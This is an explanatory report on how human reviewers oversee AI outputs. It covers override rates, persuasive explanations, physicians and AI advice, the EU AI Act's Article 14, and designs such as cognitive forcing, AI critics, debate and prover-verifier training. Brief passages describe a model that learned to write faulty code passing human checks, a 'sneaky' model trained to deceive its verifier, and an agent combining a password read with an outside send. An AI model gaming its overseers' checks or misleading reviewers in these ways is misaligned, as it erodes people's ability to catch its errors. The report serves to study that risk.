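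Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the system, and some used touch in this way to check what they had heard. The study did not compare the touchable map with speech alone, so it does not measure how many errors the map helps people catch. In a test of 393 questions before the study, Gemini's answers matched the map data 83% of the time, and at least 95% of the time for questions about directions and distances from the place under the finger.

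Touch lets the user check Gemini's description against the map's layout here, so the user can notice if Gemini misreads the map. But the trackpad and Gemini use the same map data. If that data puts the theatre on the wrong side of the street, the vibration will match the spoken description and give the user a second reason to believe the error.

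## Human reviewers, expertise and the failure to override

Some people, such as radiologists who sign off an AI's findings, have the job of catching its errors. The key behaviour for these reviewers is the override, a decision to reject what the AI recommends.

### Productive and harmful overrides

An override is productive if the AI's recommendation was wrong and harmful if the recommendation was right. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each override 100 of the 2,000.

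| Reviewer | Productive overrides | Harmful overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides at random | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Overrides only right recommendations | 0 | 100 | 200 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 5%. With no reviewer there would be 100 errors, so the second and third reviewers make things worse. A reviewer who rarely overrides may be careless or working with an excellent AI. To tell which, somebody has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

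Overriding AI more often is not necessarily better. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which an AI system read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Because they suspected bias, people overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gendered words such as "he" than when they highlighted words such as "research". Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

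Experts can sometimes reject a lot of bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that physicians who saw an AI's recommended treatment made the best choice 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, that figure would have been less than 32%. They did not do significantly better than physicians without AI.

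### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for start-ups with a social purpose. Its staff normally screen out about half of the applications before outside judges see them. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment on AI help with this screening. The researchers picked 48 of the 531 entries to a contest on health equity and recruited 228 screeners. Of these, 72 were experts, meaning MIT Solve staff, judges and affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates.

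Screeners had to fail a proposal if it fell short on any of five criteria. MIT Solve's staff regarded three of these as matters of fact: whether the project had reached the prototype stage, addressed the contest's question and used technology. They regarded the other two as matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a judge's time. Everyone could read the full application, and a clock counted down from two and a half minutes. Each person worked in two of three conditions, chosen at random:

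- no recommendation;
- a pass or fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 on each criterion;
- the same recommendations with reasons in prose.

Screeners in every condition could also open an AI-written summary of the application, so even the first group was not entirely without AI.

GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals and failed 28. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched its own.

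| GPT-4's decision | No recommendation | Recommendation only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | About 60% | About 65% |
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4's recommendation alone raised reviewers' agreement with its rejections by about 22 percentage points, and its reasons added only about five more. When GPT-4 recommended a pass, the reasons did not increase agreement further.

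The effect of the reasons also depended on the criterion. When GPT-4 failed a proposal on a matter of fact, screeners followed its decision about equally often with and without reasons. When it failed one on a matter of opinion, they followed its decision 12 percentage points more often if they saw its reasons. A screener can check whether an application includes a prototype, but has no similar way to check whether a project deserves a judge's time. This pattern fits the idea that explanations are mostly persuasive when they are hard to check.

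Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When GPT-4 marked a proposal as failing a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often, especially if they were shown the explanation it generated. The extra clicks may have been scrutiny that led to the override, but screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have been looking for evidence to justify overriding it.

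### Which rejections were wrong

Following GPT-4 is a mistake only when GPT-4 is wrong, and a contest for new ideas has no set of correct answers to check it against. The researchers therefore had experts evaluate the proposals in depth and compared the screeners' decisions with those evaluations. Four experts took part, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on Okoone's company blog. In this study, a wrong rejection is one where GPT-4 failed a proposal that the experts thought should go forward.

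The panel's judgment is a reasonable standard, since the experts assessed the proposals more thoroughly than someone could in 150 seconds. But the four experts may share the same tastes, and a project they admired may still fail. The study measures whether screeners agreed with the panel, which is not quite the same as whether they picked projects that would succeed.

The researchers' conclusions changed as they revised the paper. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions. It reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations, with or without reasons, than with no AI help, and that reasons brought no further improvement. Screeners followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later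 version, in which bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance". That version also reports that screeners given reasons overrode the AI less often when doing so would have helped, and so rejected substantially more proposals that the experts wanted to keep.

The two versions differ on whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no recommendation, but in both, adding reasons to a recommendation did not help.

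Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported the override rates in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal that the experts rated highly, screeners who saw only its recommendation overrode the rejection 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw its reasons.

This large drop probably concerns very few proposals. The 2024 figures imply that reasons lowered the override rate across all of GPT-4's rejections only from about 40% to about 35%. If reasons had no effect on how often screeners overrode correct rejections, then about an eighth of the 28 rejections, or three or four, must have been wrong. Screeners would have overridden about a third of the correct rejections with or without reasons, while reasons would have cut the share of wrong rejections they overrode from about four fifths to two fifths. On these rough figures,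 which combine two versions of the analysis, reasons removed most of the screeners' ability to tell wrong rejections from right ones. But a different batch of proposals could easily give a different result.

Whether the extra rejections matter depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The agreement rates imply that screeners passed about 69% of proposals when they saw no recommendation, 60% when they saw one, and 57% when it came with reasons. MIT Solve aims to remove about half, so some extra strictness was welcome. But rejecting a strong project ends its chances in that year's contest, while passing a weak one wastes some of a judge's time.

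According to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve later deployed a screening tool that sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". If staff concentrate on the "To Review" group, they may miss a good proposal in the "Fail" group unless someone checks there too.

### Whether expertise protects

Lane and colleagues found in 2024 that the recommendations and reasons influenced experts and non-experts in much the same way. Wright's report describes all 228 screeners as "experienced", although more than two thirds were students or recent graduates. The experts knew MIT Solve and its standards, but not necessarily the medicine or engineering behind a particular proposal.

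Physicians judging skin conditions did better. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, summarises a study of nearly 800 people led by the department's Orson Xu and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Laypeople and primary care physicians made diagnoses with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among laypeople, explanations from a language model raised accuracy most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, these explanations help laypeople on average only if the AI is right more than 62% of the time.

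Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students doing the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, which suggests that clinical practice protects against this error more than medical knowledge alone does.

Physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis, particularly if it came with a language model's explanation. An experienced doctor can check an explanation against an independent impression of the patient's skin, but someone who reads the explanation first may never form that impression.

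Research on clinicians gives further reason not to rely on expertise alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews studies of their work with AI and finds that language models help with several kinds of diagnosis on average, though the size of the benefit varies. But it also cites a study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. In another study it cites, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

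### Physicians and cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Nearly half had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from an AI assistant called CORA, with links to medical sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model.

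The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Only one physician did worse overall. Their decision to adopt CORA's answer depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it.

| Case | Outcome | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
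| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These physicians had already committed to their own answer, so answering first does not fully protect against this.

Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk, but the physicians had good reason to take the sources seriously. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA's answers were correct 92.9% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise.

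On these questions, the physicians would have scored higher by deferring more. The second-last column of the table covers 144 disagreements in which either CORA or the physician was right. Siding with CORA every time would have given 121 right answers, compared with the physicians' 101, but it would also have meant giving up all 23 right answers that CORA contradicted. The physicians' main difficulty was telling those 23 cases from the other 121, and a source that seemed to support CORA's answer did not help them.

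The study does not show that the sources caused people to switch, because the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A physician already convinced by CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously. The number of cases is also small, and the 95% interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

The results are compatible with those of the skin diagnosis study. Doctors looking at a skin condition can check the AI's explanation against what they see, while doctors answering a written question have mostly their memory to check it against, and a passage from a medical textbook may reasonably seem more reliable than their memory.

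### Workload and time pressure

Lane and colleagues link screeners' reliance on GPT-4's reasons to the mental load of rapid screening. The amount of text makes this plausible. GPT-4 wrote around 200 words of reasons for each of the five criteria, or about 1,000 words per proposal. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, but screeners had only two and a half minutes for the whole proposal. They took about as long in all three conditions, so any time they spent on the reasons must have left less for the proposal itself.

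Everyone in the experiment had the same time limit, so it cannot show whether more time would have led to more productive overrides. Shaw and Nave did vary the time allowed for their reasoning problems. A 30-second limit barely changed how often people followed the assistant's wrong answers, but it made them follow its right answers less often.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence that explanations can distract reviewers from what they should be checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI's advice about nurses' shifts. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. The researchers infer that the explanation replaced independent checking. However, people with an explanation were no more likely to accept the advice, and no more confident, than they were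 without one.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

A reviewer checking a highly accurate system spends nearly all their effort on outputs that are correct. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating human overseers may become harder and more expensive for organisations as AI becomes more reliable.

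A simple calculation, separate from their research, shows why. Suppose an employer pays reviewers a bonus for each error they find. If a check takes $2 worth of effort and finds half of all errors, the bonus that makes checking worthwhile is $40 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $400 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $4,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Such large bonuses would also tempt reviewers to raise false alarms, unless the employer also penalized harmful overrides. The employer could instead pay for time spent checking, but it may be hard to tell a reviewer who studied a file from one who just left it open on the screen.

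Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. The medical students in the skin diagnosis study deferred more, which is consistent with this argument. But those students had little experience to begin with, so the result does not show that experienced doctors lose their skill when they use AI.

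### Approving an AI agent's actions and code

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, for example by running commands, changing files or sending emails. It may ask a person for permission before a risky step, and the person overrides it by refusing.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in 1,000 of which would do harm, and a person needs 20 seconds to read each one properly. That person would spend about 33 minutes a day reading requests and would see a harmful one about every ten days. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the requests, so over a month of working days their record would differ by only about two decisions from that of someone who approved everything without reading it. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about how well its staff oversee an agent from their approval rate alone.

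A person who approves an agent's steps one at a time may also miss a danger that comes from combining them. An agent may ask to read a file that contains passwords, and an hour later ask to send a report to an outside address. Each request may look reasonable, and a person who has forgotten the first may not see why the second is dangerous.

Code is also hard to review, since a program can look tidy and run without errors but fail on a case nobody tested. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained on human approval wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people ran. The model was small and is now old, so the experiment does not show how often professional developers approve faulty code today.

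### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants and those in many medical devices. Under Article 14, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

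- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 14 therefore has to check which date applies to the system.

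*The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, argues that oversight is a necessary safeguard but that the Act's version rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement. The provision on automation bias seems optimistic, because it calls for awareness of the bias, and general warnings did little to protect participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch. A reviewer with the training to spot an error and the authority to reject it may still approve it after reading a persuasive explanation.

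The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer would accept 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 16%. But if the same misleading explanation persuades them both, they could both accept close to 40%.

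## Explanations and interfaces that support checking

Designers can try to help people catch an AI's errors by changing when people think about an answer, what they can check in it, or who else checks it. The best of these changes help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while others only make people harder to convince.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied such devices, known as cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements with reasons, and identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

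Some people saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate suggestions and 27% with forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing reversed less than half of the loss in accuracy.

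Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals (57%, compared with 56% for immediate suggestions). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. On this rough estimate, people became slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5), but they also rejected more good ones.

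Although the forcing designs worked, users tended to dislike them and rated them as more complex. The more users liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when its suggestion was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, though this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people found the right ingredient 21 percentage points more often with forcing, compared with 17 points for other people. Only those who enjoy effortful thinking also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

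What people think about during the pause may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks with plans and drafts by GPT-4o, some containing deliberate errors. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps. Neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, and participants thought the less effective exercise was more helpful. A second analysis in the same paper ranked the exercises in the opposite order for accuracy. A coding error that reversed the outcome in one analysis would explain the conflict, but until somebody resolves it, the study is weak evidence for either exercise.

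### Giving a reason for each decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a simple kind of forcing on students in a data science course at a US university. The students wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. The researchers had told it to make four of them flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure. All 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and a randomly assigned group also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

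| Condition | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 0.5 |
| Decision and written reason | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |

The d′ values are rough calculations from the two rates. When students had to write a reason, they were clearly better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones. They rejected many more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones.

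Separating the decisions did not seem to help on its own. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions with one click, and 32% did so. Among those who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who also had to write reasons. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time to decide rose from about two minutes to about five when they had to write reasons.

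Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. They often accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "stronger evidence", or assumed that more data or more references must be better. Some repeated GPT-4.1's claims about the benefits. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the dubious theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be factually wrong. Another 18 objected only that the theory did not fit their argument, so they would probably have accepted an invented theory that did.

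Tao and colleagues suggest several causes. The activity was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write careful reasons. The instructions did not tell them what to examine, such as whether a reference existed. Some students also knew too little about the subject to see what was wrong. Asking for a reason only prompts people to use knowledge they already have, so it may help well-prepared students most.

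The reasons were shallow, so it is unclear why the requirement worked. It may have made students reread the suggestions, or only signalled that some of them were bad. If it had only made students suspicious, they would probably have accepted fewer of the sound suggestions too, which did not happen. The extra time could also explain the improvement, because no group spent equally long on some other writing task. The researchers did not measure whether the final proposals were better.

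### Showing how much of a text has support

Other designs give people more to check. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people could not reliably tell true summaries from invented ones by the text alone. Each participant also rated one summary with a "Made with AI" label and one with a panel showing how many of its claims had verified support, and from which sources. The researchers call this provenance density. The table gives the average truth ratings out of 10.

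| What people saw | Invented text | True text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Provenance panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

The panel made people more willing to believe true text and less willing to believe invented text, so they were much better at telling the two apart. But the researchers had set the panel by hand and it was always correct, so a participant who read only the panel would have done very well. The experiment shows that people use such a panel, but it does not show that a working system could fill it in correctly. The topics also differed between conditions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

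The automatic version splits a text into claims, searches the web for each, and gives every source a weight between 0 and 1 for its reputation and how well it matches the claim. It then computes

score = (1 − P) × tanh(E / 5),

where P is the share of contradictory pairs when the model answers the same question five times, and tanh converts any positive number into one between 0 and 1. To get E, the system adds up the weights of the sources for each claim, raises each sum to the power 1.2, and adds the results.

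Because the formula doesn't divide by the number of claims, a richer text can score higher than a better-supported one. Suppose the model's answers never contradict each other. A short text with five claims, each with one perfect source, has an E of 5 and scores 0.76. A longer text with 20 claims, ten with one perfect source each and ten with no support, has an E of 10 and scores 0.96.

In a test on 200 answers by GPT-4o mini, the score did little better than chance. A randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 54% of the time. The evidence from web sources didn't help by itself, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. A panel based on this score would barely help readers tell true from false, and listing sources beside a common myth might make it more convincing. Links that readers can open and compare with the claim are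 safer, although most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked on one.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A simpler approach is to warn people about an answer or mark its doubtful parts. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such designs with ordinary advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again.

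The first design added a reminder to verify the information. The second highlighted words that GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. When the advice contradicted their first answer on the logic questions, people responded as follows.

| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
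|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

The d′ values are again rough calculations. Highlighting mostly raised people's threshold for accepting advice. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected 48% of the right advice, compared with 34% without highlighting, though that increase could be due to chance. Highlighting also made people take significantly longer and rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. One problem may be that a word can have a low probability only because GPT-4o could have chosen another word, even if the claim is not doubtful.

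The disclaimer did best on these questions and took hardly any extra time, which is surprising because general warnings helped little in other experiments. The improvement was only just significant, though, and did not clearly appear with the jars. Each participant also saw just four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues point out that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

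The drawback of leaving out the answer was clearest in the jar task. If any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following it, people followed good advice 91% of the time when it included the answer and 67% of the time when they had to do the last calculation themselves. For bad advice, the rates were 85% and 57%. Having to do the calculation slowed people down a lot and made them less willing to use any advice, but it didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

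### AI critics

People can also get help from a second AI system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that an AI's response counts as evidence only through a check that the person carries out. Without such a check, a second system only gives the person more persuasive text.

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI describe CriticGPT, a critic for code built on a model from the GPT-4 family. To train it, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. Other models wrote critiques of the altered code, the programmers rated the critiques, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that would earn high ratings. Because the programmers knew where each bug was, they could check whether a critique had found it without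 relying on how well the critique read.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of these false reports. Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, but made fewer false reports.

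A critique of code can supply evidence that a programmer can check. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, so a programmer can go to that line and run the program with an input that should make it fail. A programmer who lacks the time or knowledge to do this has to decide whether to believe the model that wrote the code or the one that criticized it.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 30% of sound ones, and 50 programs in 1,000 are faulty, it will raise 40 justified alarms and 285 false ones. A reviewer who trusts every alarm will reject many sound programs, and one who tires of false alarms may dismiss the justified ones too. Critics can also miss errors if they accept claims too readily, as the models in Markowitz and Hancock's study did.

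### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Ideally, each debater exposes the other's mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true and a false statement, read three short arguments from each side, and chose again.

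People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. When a single model argued for one of the answers, which was false half the time, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because people had to pick the true statement from a pair, a rise in accuracy means they got better at telling true statements from false ones, not just more cautious.

The advantage of debate is less certain than it appears from these figures. The people who read debates happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve. They finished only about nine percentage points more accurate than people with a single adviser, and in groups of this size that difference could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not raise it further.

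Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. A company that replaces human judges with models therefore cannot assume that debate will help.

These debates gave people a second persuasive argument but few facts they could verify for themselves. The second argument may still have helped by drawing attention to weak points in the first. Some earlier debates supplied more evidence. Carro and colleagues report that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In many of these experiments, debaters could support their case with quotations that the system had verified against the text, which gave the judge firmer evidence than two confident arguments alone. Without a hidden text, debate has not consistently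 done better than letting AI judges answer directly.

### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers in which mistakes are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. They repeated two steps:

1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct.
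2. They trained a larger model to play two roles. In its helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.

The verifier is meant to accept the helpful model's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution (soundness). Rewarding a model only for convincing the verifier would teach it to persuade. Here, the helpful role also requires a correct answer, and the sneaky role gives the verifier practice at spotting deception.

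As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's, because its mistakes grew subtler. The same training also produced a model that was better at misleading people, so the method protects users only if they get the helpful one.

Training a model to write clear solutions also made it less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". A model trained only to be correct solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions seemed clearer, and accuracy did not suffer, but the method has not yet been tested with human readers.

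School mathematics suits this method because each problem has a known answer and a reader can check every line. It is harder to see how to train a model to write checkable advice on whether a company should buy a competitor.

### A test for an oversight interface

An organisation does not have to guess whether a new interface helps its reviewers. It can test the interface in five steps:

1. Collect outputs whose correctness experts have established, and insert known errors into some of them.
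2. Prepare each output in both the old and the new presentation without changing the answer.
3. Randomly assign the presentation, so that each reviewer sees an output only once.
4. Record how often reviewers accept right and wrong outputs, whether they open sources or recompute figures, and how long they take.
5. Ask for satisfaction ratings, but report them separately.

The inserted errors should resemble the system's real ones. The bugs that programmers inserted for CriticGPT were subtler and more serious than the bugs people had already caught in ordinary use, so a test should include both kinds. If the organisation runs the test during real work, it must remove the inserted errors before anyone acts on them.

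Asking a model for a different style of explanation can change its conclusion. Marusich and colleagues kept the answer fixed by using only cases in which GPT-4o made the same prediction in all three styles.

The timing of errors also matters. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues placed one wrong AI answer in each block of five tasks. As the 50 tasks went on, the 47 participants generally accepted more of the wrong answers and spent less time on each task. A test with all its errors near the beginning would have missed this increase in accepted errors.

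Inserting errors also reduces the number of outputs the test needs. If reviewers judge 100 wrong outputs and accept 30, the 95% interval for the rate at which they accept wrong outputs is roughly 21% to 39%. Collecting 100 natural errors from a system that is wrong 1% of the time would take about 10,000 outputs. But reviewers who see many errors may become unusually suspicious, so the organisation should repeat part of the test with fewer errors.

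The following figures are invented. They compare a plain interface with a more polished one that adds a fluent summary to each output.

| Measure | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Right outputs accepted | 84% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30% | 55% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Reviews in which the person opened a source | 40% | 22% |
| Median time per output | 70 seconds | 45 seconds |

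Reviewers prefer the polished version and work faster with it, but they are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Overall accuracy would hide this problem. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, reviewers using the plain version accept 30 errors and reject 144 right outputs, for a total of 174 mistakes. With the polished version, they accept 55 errors and reject 90 right outputs, for a total of 145. The polished version is still the worse choice if accepting an error does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right output, as it surely would for many medical decisions.

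### Whether friction harms people who already doubt AI

Some people trust AI too little, and making them wait or justify themselves could lead them to ignore even more good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time.

Such friction could also make users less accurate. In the logic experiment, highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice already had the right answer, highlighting would lower accuracy if the AI were right in more than 56% of its disagreements with users. A current model advising a novice would often exceed that.

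The objection is much weaker against remedies that help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Students who had to write reasons accepted at least as many sound suggestions as before. The provenance panel, when correct, raised belief in true text, which is what someone who doubts AI too much needs. Such people may still resent the extra work, and taking five minutes instead of two is a real burden for someone who would have decided correctly anyway. An organisation can limit this burden by asking for reasons only when a mistake would be serious.

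An organisation should find out how often its reviewers accept right and wrong AI outputs before it slows them down. If they accept 95% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, slowing them down could prevent many errors. If they accept 60% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, there are few wrong outputs left to catch, and they would benefit more from evidence that helps them recognise a right answer.
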